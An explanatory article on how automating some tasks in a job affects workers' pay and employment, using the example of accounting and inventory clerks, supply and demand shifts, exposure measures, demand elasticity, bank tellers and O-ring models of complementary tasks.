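# How automating part of a job changes workers' pay and numbers

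## Tasks, jobs and two ways automation can change pay

Partial automation means that machines do some of the tasks in a job while people still do the others. Its effects on pay and employment vary widely, even between occupations that the same technology changed at the same time. In 1980, for example, accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States both spent much of their time on routine tasks, which follow explicit rules that a programmer can write into conventional software. Computers took over many of these tasks during the next four decades. By 2018 there were fewer accounting clerks and they were better paid, while inventory clerks had grown in number but were worse paid.

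*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) estimated the changes from US census and survey data. David Autor is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Neil Thompson directs a research group on technology and the economy. The paper's category of accounting clerks includes bookkeepers and auditing clerks.

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Change | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 | Change |
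|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Real pay is pay adjusted for inflation. The dollar figures are geometric means, which give very high earners less weight than ordinary averages. In 1980 the typical inventory clerk earned about 9 per cent more than the typical accounting clerk, but by 2018 the accounting clerk earned about 46 per cent more.

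The two occupations differ in the work that computers left for people. Accounting clerks in 1980 recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements (checking a firm's own records against the bank's), looked for discrepancies and compiled tables and graphs. Software took over much of this and left clerks with problems and decisions that require specialised knowledge. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson describe the split slightly differently: software removed filing and basic arithmetic, and clerks kept "complex reconciliation". The two descriptions are compatible if software matched the straightforward entries and people dealt with the rest. Some routine work also remains, since the entry for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, still includes routine calculating, posting and verifying.

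Inventory clerks used to check that stock met specifications, compile inventories and compute prices. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over the tracking and the price calculations, which had once required considerable training. Clerks kept mainly physical tasks such as counting, stocking and weighing. An official definition, *Stock Clerks and Order Fillers* (2001), gives an idea of the later job, which involved receiving and storing goods, filling shelves and customers' orders, and some marking of prices. In Autor and Thompson's interpretation, computers took over the easier part of the accounting clerk's job but the harder part of the inventory clerk's.

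The figures for accounting clerks are more dependable than those for inventory clerks. The US census changed its occupation categories markedly in 2000, according to IPUMS's *2000 Occupation Codes (OCC)*, part of the documentation for the data that Autor and Thompson used. A Census Bureau conversion table places 93 per cent of the accounting clerks of 1990 in the equivalent new category. It places 87 per cent of stock and inventory clerks, about 621,000 people, in a new category of stock clerks and order fillers, but that category also includes about 574,000 people whom the 1990 census had counted as "stock handlers and baggers". With some smaller transfers, the new category would have held at least 1.3 million people in 1990, against 712,000 in the old one. Autor and Thompson use categories harmonised to make different years comparable. If the harmonisation does not separate out the former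 handlers and baggers, much of the recorded growth in the number of inventory clerks, and perhaps some of the fall in their pay, comes from the reclassification.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A task is a single activity within a job, such as reconciling a bank statement, and nearly every job contains several. A radiologist reads X-rays but also consults patients, manages staff and documents findings. A plumber fixes pipes but also diagnoses faults, estimates costs and orders supplies. Under full automation, machines would do all of a job's tasks and nobody would hold the job. When a job is only partly automated, someone still does the remaining tasks, and the effect on that person's pay depends on what those tasks are as well as on which ones were automated.

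Tasks differ in the expertise they need. Expertise here means the ability to perform a specific task that not every worker can perform. In lecture slides, Autor and Thompson illustrate its value with two occupations that both keep traffic from colliding. Crossing guards had median annual earnings of $36,370, and air traffic controllers $137,380. Most adults could quickly learn to guard a crossing, but very few could direct aircraft without long training. Within an occupation, an expert task needs more expertise than the occupation's average task, and an inexpert task needs less. For example, proofreading is an expert task for an editorial assistant but an inexpert one for a professor.

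Employers often give expert and inexpert tasks to the same person because the tasks are hard to separate. Professional workers usually file their own travel expenses, for example, because only the traveller knows the reason for each cost. Economists call this grouping "bundling". Autor and Thompson assume a strict form of it, in which every worker in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. Under this assumption, a person who can count stock but cannot compute prices cannot work as an inventory clerk until a scanner computes the prices.

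Many studies of automation rely on a simpler measure, exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss, though people often read it that way. Autor and Thompson's slides, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (2024), reproduce several estimates under a heading about economists who equate exposure with job loss. One comes from a 2024 paper in *Science* by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Their ratings date from an early version of GPT-4. The models alone were relevant to about 14 per cent of the tasks in an average occupation, and the share rose to between 46 and 55 per cent when additional software was built around them. In an exploratory exercise, however, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that such systems could fully automate only 1.86 per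 cent of tasks without human oversight.

Language models have advanced a long way since then, so these percentages are out of date. They still show how far exposure and full automation can differ, even in one study of one technology. An exposure figure also doesn't show whether the exposed tasks are the ones that kept most applicants out, which was the difference between the two groups of clerks. Two occupations can each have half their tasks exposed and still differ in this way.

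### Demand shifts and supply shifts

Economists describe the market for an occupation with two curves. The labour demand curve shows how many workers employers want at each wage, and it usually slopes downwards because employers want fewer workers when each costs more. The labour supply curve shows how many qualified people offer to do the work at each wage. It usually slopes upwards because better pay draws people from other jobs. Pay tends to settle where the two curves cross.

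Suppose employers in a town want 100 clerks at $20 an hour, and exactly 100 qualified people will work for that wage. Each dollar off the wage leads employers to want five more clerks and leads five clerks to look for other work. Now software does part of the job, and employers want 20 fewer clerks at any given wage. This change in how many workers employers want at a given wage is called a demand shift. At $20 there are now 100 people for 80 posts, so employers can pay less. Pay falls to $18, where employers want 90 clerks and 90 people still want the work.

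Suppose instead that the software removes the need for a difficult skill, so that 20 more people are qualified and willing to work as clerks at any given wage. At $20 there are now 120 people for 100 posts. Pay again falls to $18, but this time the number of clerks rises to 110, because employers hire more when clerks are cheaper. This is a supply shift, a change in how many qualified people are willing to work at a given wage. Incumbents, the people already in the occupation, lose $2 an hour. Entrants, who join after the requirements change, may well gain if their previous jobs paid less than $18.

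Both shifts can also run the other way, which gives four cases for the imaginary town:

| Change at any given wage | Hourly pay | Clerks employed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20 | 100 |
| Employers want 20 fewer clerks | $18 | 90 |
| Employers want 20 more clerks | $22 | 110 |
| 20 more qualified people offer themselves | $18 | 110 |
| 20 fewer qualified people offer themselves | $22 | 90 |

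Pay and the number of workers move in the same direction when demand shifts and in opposite directions when supply shifts. Pay falls to $18 in two of the cases, so to tell the shifts apart we also need to know whether employment rose or fell.

Autor and Thompson link each kind of shift to a different feature of the tasks that machines remove. An occupation's task quantity is the number of tasks in it, whatever their difficulty. Removing tasks leaves less work for people in the occupation, which acts like a fall in demand. Changing the expertise that the remaining tasks require changes how many people qualify, which acts like a change in supply. The same software can both reduce the number of tasks and change the expertise required.

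Most earlier research gave little reason to expect different outcomes for the two groups of clerks. In the traditional human-capital view, a skill earns the same price wherever people use it, so a cheap electronic substitute for routine skills should lower pay in both occupations. In the task models that economists have developed since the early 2000s, automation takes work away from people but also raises productivity. The net effect on pay can be negative or positive, but it should be similar for workers who lose similar routine tasks. Forecasts based on exposure to automation imply lower demand, and therefore lower pay, for both groups.

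For both kinds of clerk, pay and employment moved in opposite directions. A demand shift alone could not produce this if the supply and demand curves have their usual slopes. Accounting clerks match the case in which fewer people qualify for the job, and inventory clerks match the case in which more do. Two clerical jobs are not enough to establish the point, but Autor and Thompson also built a formal model of how automation changes who qualifies and tested its predictions on 303 US occupations.

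Even for these two jobs there is a rival explanation. Autor and Thompson concede that accounting clerks may have become so productive that employers could get all the bookkeeping they wanted from fewer people. Their model rules this out by assumption. This explanation accounts for the fall in numbers better than the rise in pay. To explain both, it needs an additional cause, such as the lowest-paid clerks leaving, which would raise average pay even if nobody who stayed got a raise.

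### Comparisons with the rest of the economy

Claims in this field that an occupation's pay has risen or fallen usually compare it with the economy-wide average. If average pay rises by 25 per cent and an occupation's pay rises by 10 per cent, its relative pay has fallen, although its workers can buy more than before. The same applies to numbers of workers, so an occupation that grows by 20 per cent while total employment grows by 50 per cent has shrunk as a share of the total.

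Measuring the clerks' pay against the average for all workers makes the accounting clerks' gain smaller and the inventory clerks' loss larger, though the direction of each change stays the same. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson report average pay across all workers on the same logarithmic basis. Converted into dollars, their figures imply an average of about $16 an hour in 1980 and about $20 in 2018, a rise of roughly a quarter. Accounting clerks' pay rose from about 81 per cent of the average to about 90 per cent, a relative gain of around 11 per cent, compared with a 39 per cent rise in real pay. Inventory clerks went from about 89 per cent of the average to about 61 per cent. That is a relative loss of about 30 per cent, while their real pay fell by 13 per cent.

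Comparing occupations can show that one gained relative to another, but it cannot show whether automation raised or lowered pay and employment across the whole economy, because the same change in every occupation cancels out.

Thompson, in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, says satellite navigation led to "lower wages, but many more drivers" in the taxi trade because it made detailed knowledge of local streets unnecessary. Autor, in Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*, says the number of drivers grew by 249 per cent between 2000 and 2020 but describes their wages as stagnant. The two accounts need not conflict, because pay that is stagnant in absolute terms still falls relative to the average when average pay is rising. Autor contrasts the drivers with proofreaders, whose pay rose and whose numbers declined as software took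 over spell-checking and the job came to include more help with the writing itself. The taxi case is harder to interpret because ride-hailing companies such as Uber arrived in the same years and made it easier to find a ride, so demand for drivers probably changed along with the supply of people able to do the job.

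## Why automating 30 per cent of a job need not cut employment by 30 per cent

When machines take over 30 per cent of a job, the employer needs 30 per cent fewer workers if output does not change, the remaining tasks take as long as before, and those tasks can be divided among fewer people. Suppose a payroll office has 100 clerks who produce a fixed number of payslips each month, and software takes over tasks that used to fill 30 per cent of their time. Under these conditions, 70 clerks can produce the same payslips. More generally, if machines take over a share x of the working time under the same conditions, the employer needs 1 − x times as many workers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, includes the same reasoning: when workers become more productive at the same tasks, employers need fewer of them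 "to do the same amount of work".

The expectation that employment will fall by 30 per cent depends on output staying the same. That is plausible for payslips, because a firm doesn't need more of them when they become cheaper. But when automation lowers the cost of making cloth or cars, competition tends to bring down the price, and people buy more. Employment may then fall by less than 30 per cent, or even rise, depending on how much more they buy.

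### Exposure figures read as job losses

People often apply the proportional argument to studies of exposure without noticing that they are assuming fixed output. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation over the next decade or so. In *Toil and Technology* (2015), the economist James Bessen thought it unlikely that nearly half of all jobs were about to disappear, because a computer that can do some of a job's tasks does not necessarily eliminate the job. Frey and Osborne had themselves written of employment "at risk in the near future", as quoted in Bessen's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019). Their 47 per cent includes everyone who works in a high-risk occupation, whether or not that person's job would disappear.

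The study of language models by Eloundou and colleagues has been misread in a similar way. In the 2023 version, they estimated that about 80 per cent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 per cent could have at least half affected. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that they counted a task as directly exposed if access to a language model would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half. They were clear that this measured whether AI could play a part in a job, not how much of the job it could take over. Yet Imas writes that people who hear that a job is "80% exposed" imagine 80 per cent of it disappearing.

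Under this definition, the proportional argument fails even when output is fixed. Suppose the exposed tasks fill 30 per cent of each clerk's week and a language model halves the time they take. That saves 15 per cent of the week, so the payroll office would still need 85 of its 100 clerks. It could manage with 70 only if the exposed tasks took no time.

Caveats have had little effect on how such figures spread. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a ranking of occupations by exposure that went viral as evidence of coming job losses. He then explained that a language model had generated the scores as a quick measure of how digital each job was, and that they were never a serious forecast. More careful measures are also limited. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the main ones and concluded that they measure whether automation is feasible but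 leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely it is and how fast it happens. The review also found it unclear whether exposure is good or bad for workers.

Automation has rarely eliminated whole occupations. Bessen traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. Others disappeared because people stopped wanting the service, as with boarding-house keepers, or because a technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. However, an occupation counted as surviving may have kept only a small fraction of its workers.

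### Lower prices and higher sales

The price elasticity of demand, written ε, measures how strongly sales respond to price. If ε is 2, a price cut of 1 per cent raises sales by about 2 per cent. If ε is 0, customers buy the same amount at any price, which is what the proportional argument assumes.

The effect on employment is easiest to calculate when labour is the only cost of making a product, the machines are free, wages stay fixed and competition forces firms to pass on all their savings to customers:

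1. Each unit of the product needs 1 − x as much labour as before, so its price falls to 1 − x of the old price.
2. Sales rise to (1 − x)^(−ε) times their old level.
3. Employment equals labour per unit multiplied by units sold, so it changes to (1 − x) × (1 − x)^(−ε), or (1 − x)^(1 − ε), of its old level.

With x = 0.3 and ε = 2, for instance, the price falls by 30 per cent and sales roughly double. Each unit needs only 70 per cent of the labour it used to, but firms make so many more units that employment rises by 43 per cent. With ε = 1, the extra sales exactly offset the labour saved.

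This is the basis of the common rule that automation creates jobs in an industry when demand is elastic (ε above 1) and destroys them when it is inelastic (ε below 1). Bessen derives the rule from a similar model, and Imas illustrates it with a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten a day, the firm will dismiss nine workers if customers still want only ten a day in total, but it will hire more if the lower price attracts enough new customers.

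But machines are rarely free, so suppose a machine costs a fraction c of the labour it replaces. The cost of a unit then falls only to 1 − x + cx times its old level, and employment becomes (1 − x)(1 − x + cx)^(−ε) times its old level. The table shows how many workers an industry that started with 100 would employ after machines took over 30 per cent of the work.

| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Free machines | Machines at half the cost of the labour | Machines at 90 per cent of the cost |
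|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 76 | 71 |
| 1 | 100 | 82 | 72 |
| 2 | 143 | 97 | 74 |
| 3 | 204 | 114 | 77 |

When machines cost half as much as the labour they replace, the price falls by 15 per cent instead of 30, and employment holds steady only if ε is about 2.2. When they cost 90 per cent as much, the price falls by 3 per cent and ε would have to be about 11.7. The machines take over the same amount of work in every column, but expensive machines leave little saving to pass on to customers. For small amounts of automation, the elasticity needed to keep everyone employed is roughly 1/(1 − c), which equals 1 only when machines are free. The common rule is therefore too simple, because employment can fall even when demand is elastic.

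A similar difficulty arises for workers whose pay is a small part of a product's cost. Suppose bookkeepers make up a tenth of a manufacturer's costs and free software takes over 30 per cent of their work. Total costs fall by 3 per cent, and the manufacturer would again need an elasticity of about 11.7 to sell enough extra goods to keep all its bookkeepers. Strong demand for a firm's goods therefore gives its bookkeepers little protection, unless the firm also wants more bookkeeping done when it becomes cheaper.

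Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, derives a more general formula for how automation changes a firm's employment. Employment rises because lower costs attract customers. It falls because machines take over tasks, and to the extent that the firm changes its methods to rely more on the tasks that have become cheaper. Even with elastic demand, employment can fall overall if the cost savings are small.

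Demand is usually much more elastic for a single firm than for an industry, because a firm that cuts its price can take customers from its competitors. The Congressional Research Service describes a study in which firms that adopted early forms of AI between 2010 and 2023 grew faster than others in their industries. They also employed more people overall, including in jobs where AI could do more of the tasks. This is good evidence that adopting firms can grow, but weak evidence about total employment because, as Restrepo points out, comparisons between firms include business that adopters took from their competitors, and those competitors may have cut jobs as a result.

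### Markets that become saturated

The elasticity of demand for a product can change a great deal over time. Bessen estimated it for three US industries near the beginning and end of long periods of automation:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

All three industries gained jobs for decades while their productivity rose quickly, then lost them. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles increased nearly thirtyfold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth increased a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. The power loom and later improvements removed 98 per cent of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers grew over the century. By the second half of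 the twentieth century, rising productivity was reducing employment instead. US makers of woven cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011. In steel, the number fell from over 500,000 to 100,000.

Bessen's explanation is that demand becomes saturated. People value some uses of a product more than others. Someone might buy a first set of clothes even at a very high price, but buy cloth for curtains only when it is cheap. While cloth is expensive, a price cut makes many more uses affordable. Once it is cheap enough for nearly every use, a further cut adds few sales.

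A simple version of the model shows how this makes employment grow and then decline. In it, the possible uses of cloth are spread evenly in value from nothing up to $10 a yard, and people buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. The elasticity of demand is then 4 at a price of $8, 1 at $5 and 0.25 at $2. If labour is the only cost and wages are constant, employment rises as automation lowers the price from $10 to $5, then falls as the price drops further. People buy four times as much cloth at $2 as at $8, but each yard takes a quarter of the labour, so employment is the same at both prices.

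In a saturated market, automating 30 per cent of a job would cut employment by close to 30 per cent. With the elasticities for the later period in Bessen's table, between 70 and 74 of every 100 workers would remain, even if the machines were free.

Bessen calls the elasticities "very rough", and they depend on an assumption about how the values of different uses are distributed. The model fits the history of consumption closely, but other models of a product that spreads and then becomes commonplace might fit it closely too. The model also leaves out foreign competition. Actual employment fell below its predictions in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995, when some jobs were lost to globalisation. Still, the early and late estimates differ so widely that moderate errors would not change the overall pattern.

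Services may not follow the same course as cloth and steel. Bessen suggests that AI will add jobs in markets with large unmet needs, which might include some financial and health services, and remove them where customers already have most of what they want. He made this argument in 2019 and limited it to the next ten or twenty years. AI might make services cheap enough to saturate these markets too. It might also become able to do entire jobs, and extra demand would then no longer help the people who used to do them.

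### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bank tellers are probably the best-known example of workers who kept their jobs after machines took over a central task. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) traces the first automated teller machine (ATM) in a US bank to a Chemical Bank branch on Long Island in 1969. The country had about 100,000 ATMs by 1990 and about 400,000 by 2015. In a 2011 interview, President Barack Obama cited ATMs as an example of technology that allowed businesses to manage with fewer workers.

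Yet the number of tellers had risen, from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School. Bessen argues that these jobs survived partly because branches became cheaper to run. In the average urban market, a branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004. Banks competed for customers by opening more branches, and the number in urban areas grew by 43 per cent. Bessen also argues that the tellers' remaining work became more valuable, because they had more time to get to know customers, especially small businesses, and to sell them financial services.

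Bessen's figures show that new branches offset most, but not all, of the loss. The number of tellers per branch fell by 35 per cent, from 20 to 13, so with a fixed number of branches 65 of every 100 tellers would have remained. With 43 per cent more branches, the figure is about 93. To keep all 100, banks would have needed 54 per cent more branches. Other causes, such as growth in population and banking, therefore probably explain much of the doubling of teller jobs between 1970 and 2010. Banks also had reasons besides lower costs to open more branches. A 1994 federal law, for example, made it easier for them to operate branches in more than one state.

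In 2019, Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* could still present bank tellers as workers whose jobs had survived automation. The number of tellers has since fallen sharply. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Tellers*, puts it at 339,200 in 2025, about 43 per cent below the 2010 figure if the two counts are comparable. The bureau expects a further fall of 13 per cent by 2035, to 294,500, while total US employment grows by 3 per cent.

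The bureau expects the decline for two reasons. Customers who can deposit a cheque with a phone visit branches less often, and banks have been closing branches. Each remaining branch will also need fewer tellers, because newer machines can do tasks such as issuing debit cards, and a teller on a video link can serve customers at several locations.

The decline does not refute Bessen's account of the earlier period. The ATM made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, whereas online banking gave customers a substitute for visiting a branch, which reduced the demand for branches at any given cost. Bessen's model of saturation could not have predicted this, because it assumes that no close substitute appears, or at least that its price changes little. In other occupations too, an elasticity estimated while a service has no good substitute may be of little use once one arrives.

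### Pay and employment across the economy

The calculations so far hold wages fixed and cover one product at a time. If wages can change, lower demand for an occupation may reduce its workers' pay and so eliminate fewer of their jobs. Workers who lose tasks may also move to other jobs and compete with the people already there. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, economists at MIT and Yale, have built a model of the whole economy that includes these effects.

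In their task model, making anything requires a set of tasks, and firms give each task to whichever workers or machines can do it most cheaply. To make a smartphone, for instance, firms must design it, assemble it, check its quality and sell it, and either people or robots might do the assembly. Automation makes machines the cheaper choice for some tasks that people used to do. This has two opposing effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect reduces demand because machines take over work that people did. The productivity effect increases demand for labour in the tasks that people still do, because lower costs allow the economy to produce more.

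Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, give a simple equation for the case in which each group of workers can do only its own tasks. For small changes, it amounts to:

change in a group's wage = (growth in total output − share of the group's tasks lost) ÷ λ

Here λ measures how easily firms can substitute one task for another. Suppose λ is 1 and machines take over 10 per cent of a group's tasks. If total output grows by 2 per cent as a result, the group's wage falls by about 8 per cent. Its wage would rise only if output grew by more than 10 per cent. A small group can easily lose from a technology that makes the economy richer, because it bears all the displacement but shares the benefit of higher output with all other workers.

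In this model automation always raises the average wage. This result depends on competitive markets, a supply of machines that can expand without raising their price, and production that can grow in proportion to its inputs. A particular group's pay can still fall in real terms, but Restrepo shows that this happens only if its workers cannot easily move to other tasks and the cost savings are small. If they can move easily, they spread the loss by competing for other people's work, and everyone's pay rises a little. If the savings are large enough, the productivity effect outweighs the displacement. The machines that harm workers most are therefore often what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies, which are just cheap enough to replace people but not cheap enough to make the economy much more productive.

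Automation also affects labour's share of income, the proportion that goes to workers rather than to the owners of machines and other capital. In the earlier example, where machines cost half as much as labour, workers receive 70 of every 85 dollars that firms spend after automation, or 82 per cent, compared with all of it before. Higher sales can restore the number of jobs but not this percentage. Studies of industrial robots have found a similar pattern. Restrepo summarises one he conducted with Acemoglu, in which a US industry that went from no robots to ten per thousand workers increased the value it produced by 12.5 per cent, while its employment fell by 6.25 per cent and labour's share by 5 percentage points.

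In the model, new tasks for people counter displacement by raising both the demand for labour and its share of income. Advances in imaging, for example, made radiology a major occupation, and computers created work for programmers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, attribute the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth. A forecast that counts only the tasks machines will take over leaves out new tasks and productivity growth.

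Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the effects of automation and new tasks by comparing 500 groups of US workers, defined by education, age, sex, race and whether they were born in the US, between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by about 12 per cent relative to other groups and it worked 8.2 per cent fewer hours per person. When a group gained 10 per cent more new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5 per cent and it worked 26 per cent more hours.

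The first of these results does not establish the proportional argument, although pay and hours both fell by roughly the share of tasks lost. It compares groups of workers, so it leaves out any productivity gain that all the groups shared. The groups are also broad and spread across many occupations, and the estimates measure how much of a group's work machines took over without distinguishing harder tasks from easier ones.

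## How automating some tasks changes the value of the rest

The proportional argument also assumes that a job's remaining tasks take as long as before. This is reasonable for payslips, since a clerk can't improve a correct payslip by spending longer on it. But a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents can spend longer on a client's strategy, and may come up with a better one. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, calls this the focus mechanism, in which a worker uses the time freed by automation to do the remaining tasks better.

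Automating some tasks changes the value of the rest most when tasks are complementary, meaning that doing one well makes doing the others well more valuable. A cook who gets most of a recipe right may still serve an inedible meal. Imas points out that exposure scores usually leave out these links, because they add up the effects on each task as if automating one didn't affect the rest. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on complementary tasks and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory, a worker who makes slightly fewer errors at every step produces much more overall, because the improvements multiply.

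### The O-ring model of a job

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's idea to a single worker's job. Their model works as follows:

1. A job has n tasks, and its output is the quality of each task multiplied together. If the quality of any task is zero, so is output.
2. The worker has h hours. The quality of a task is a times the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's productivity. The worker does best to divide the time equally, which gives each task a quality of a·h/n and the job an output of (a·h/n)^n.
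3. The firm rents machines for k of the tasks. Each machine does its task at a fixed quality, θ.
4. The worker now divides the same h hours among n − k tasks, so the quality of each rises to a·h/(n − k). Output becomes θ^k × (a·h/(n − k))^(n − k).

Suppose a job has five tasks and output is the product of their qualities. The worker does each task at a quality of 1, so output is 1. Machines then take over two tasks and do each at a quality of θ. The worker has two-thirds more time for each of the other three, and their quality rises to 1.67. Output is now about 4.63 × θ², which exceeds the original output if θ is above about 0.46. A machine slightly less than half as good as the worker was at the same task can therefore increase output.

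| Tasks done by machines | Quality of each human task | Output if θ = 1 | θ needed to match original output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.44 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 4.63 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 6.25 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.67 |
| 5 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Automating one task also changes how much a firm gains from automating another. Suppose θ is 1 and renting each machine costs the equivalent of 1.7 units of output. One machine would leave the firm with 0.74 units after rent, which is less than it started with, but two would leave it with 1.23. A firm may therefore adopt no machines for years and then several at once, even if they improve gradually. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices overstate displacement when tasks are complementary.

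### How far the result depends on multiplication

In this model, doubling the quality of all five tasks multiplies output by 32, which would be extraordinary in most jobs. A more cautious version uses the geometric average of the five qualities, so doubling them all only doubles output. The machines still need a quality of 0.46, but two machines as good as the worker now raise output by 36 per cent instead of 363 per cent.

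How good the machines need to be also depends on how the tasks combine. In the table, machines again take over two of five tasks, and original output is set at 100. Complementarity increases with each row down the table.

| How the qualities combine | θ needed to match original output | Output if θ = 0.5 | Output if θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0 | 120 | 140 |
| Geometric average | 0.46 | 103 | 136 |
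| Harmonic average, which gives weak tasks more weight | 0.63 | 86 | 132 |
| Quality of the worst task | 1.00 | 50 | 100 |

Freed time can raise output even if task qualities are not multiplied together, and even if the tasks are not complementary. A poor machine does more harm when tasks are strongly complementary, because good work on the other tasks cannot make up for it. Freed time helps less if extra time does little to improve quality. If quality rises only with the square root of the time spent, the machines in the original model need a quality of 0.68, and if extra time makes no difference, they must be as good as the worker was.

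Records of how people spend their time could help show whether a job's tasks are complements or substitutes. According to *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), people who become better at a task spend less time on it if their tasks are complements, and more if they are substitutes. But the answer may depend on more than the nature of the work. In Valenzuela-Stookey's model in *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025), the same tasks can act as substitutes when information problems between firms and workers are small and as complements when they are large.

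Workers may also be reluctant to give up a task that a machine can do, because practising it makes them better at related ones. A programmer who never writes simple code, for instance, might become worse at spotting errors in difficult code. *Workflows and Automation* shows that when tasks are linked in this way, automating the first few may add little or nothing to output, while automating the rest adds more.

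### Output per worker, pay and jobs

Higher output per worker doesn't necessarily raise pay. The firm has to pay for the machines, and competition may pass much of the gain to customers. If employers set pay by how much an additional hour of work adds to output, pay rises only if that hour becomes more valuable. In the five-task example with multiplied qualities, this happens when θ exceeds 0.6. With the geometric or harmonic average, θ must exceed 1.67, so the machines must be better at their tasks than the worker becomes at the remaining ones. This is because the worker already spends more time on each remaining task, so a further hour improves it by a smaller proportion.

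The case for higher pay therefore depends heavily on output rising steeply with quality. Gans and Goldfarb say only that labour income can rise under partial automation. Gans adds that the effect on pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is a realistic prospect, because the worker may be more valuable to the firm, but the firm also has a better alternative.

Whether firms need fewer workers after automating part of a job depends largely on how much more customers buy when the service becomes both cheaper and better. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI did 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent could expand to fill people's working day. Gans replies that lawyers in this position might instead have less legal work to do, and firms might need fewer of them.

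### Evidence from US companies

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested whether the way automation is spread across a job's tasks matters. They used about 58 million LinkedIn profiles and 14 million job postings linked to publicly traded US companies, and their main analysis covers 2014 to 2023. They used a language model to extract more than a million specific uses of AI, such as forecasting fraud in car loans, from the profiles of people who had built AI applications for their employers. They then compared the wording of these uses with about 20,000 task descriptions in O*NET and counted the closest 5 per cent of matches as exposure to AI.

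Companies seemed to want less human work on the exposed tasks. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, related skills made up about 2 per cent less of the skills in the company's job postings over the next five years.

Hampole and colleagues then calculated the average exposure of each occupation's tasks in each company, and the concentration of that exposure, measured by its variance across tasks. Suppose two jobs each have five equally important tasks and an average exposure of 0.2. Concentration is zero if every task has an exposure of 0.2, but 0.16 if one task has an exposure of 1 and the others have none. In their model, higher average exposure usually reduces demand for an occupation's workers, but higher concentration increases it because workers can move their time to the tasks that AI does not affect. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues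 (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which displaced operators, with software that handles only an academic's expense reports.

Simple comparisons could be misleading because companies choose whether and how to use AI. They might automate jobs that are already hard to fill. The researchers therefore used an instrument, something that affects AI adoption but should not otherwise affect employment. They chose the universities where each company had recruited in 2005–2009. If many of those universities' graduates later went into AI work, the company could hire AI specialists more easily. BNY Mellon and State Street, for instance, are similar financial companies that recruited from different universities. The researchers used the AI applications that other companies had adopted to predict which occupations AI would affect.

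The table shows how a difference of one standard deviation changed an occupation's employment in a company over five years.

| | Simple comparison | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Higher average exposure | −5.7 to −8.7% | −10.4 to −15.6% |
| More concentrated exposure | +1.3 to +1.9% | +7.5 to +9.1% |
| More use of AI by the company | +10 to +11% | about +20% |

The effects go in the directions the model predicts, but the size of the offset from concentration depends heavily on the instrument. Hampole and colleagues attribute the much smaller figures in the simple comparison to measurement error, because many companies have few recorded AI applications. The results became only slightly weaker when they left out high-tech industries, the 50 companies with the most AI workers and the 50 universities that had produced the most AI workers.

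The opposing effects largely cancelled out. In business and financial occupations, average exposure to AI reduced employment by 9.8 per cent relative to the average for all occupations. The concentration of that exposure in a few tasks added back 5.9 per cent and the growth of companies using AI added 1.7 per cent, leaving a net loss of 2.2 per cent. Food preparation employment fell by 4.6 per cent on the same measure, even though AI could do little of the work, because employers in that field seldom adopted AI and grew more slowly.

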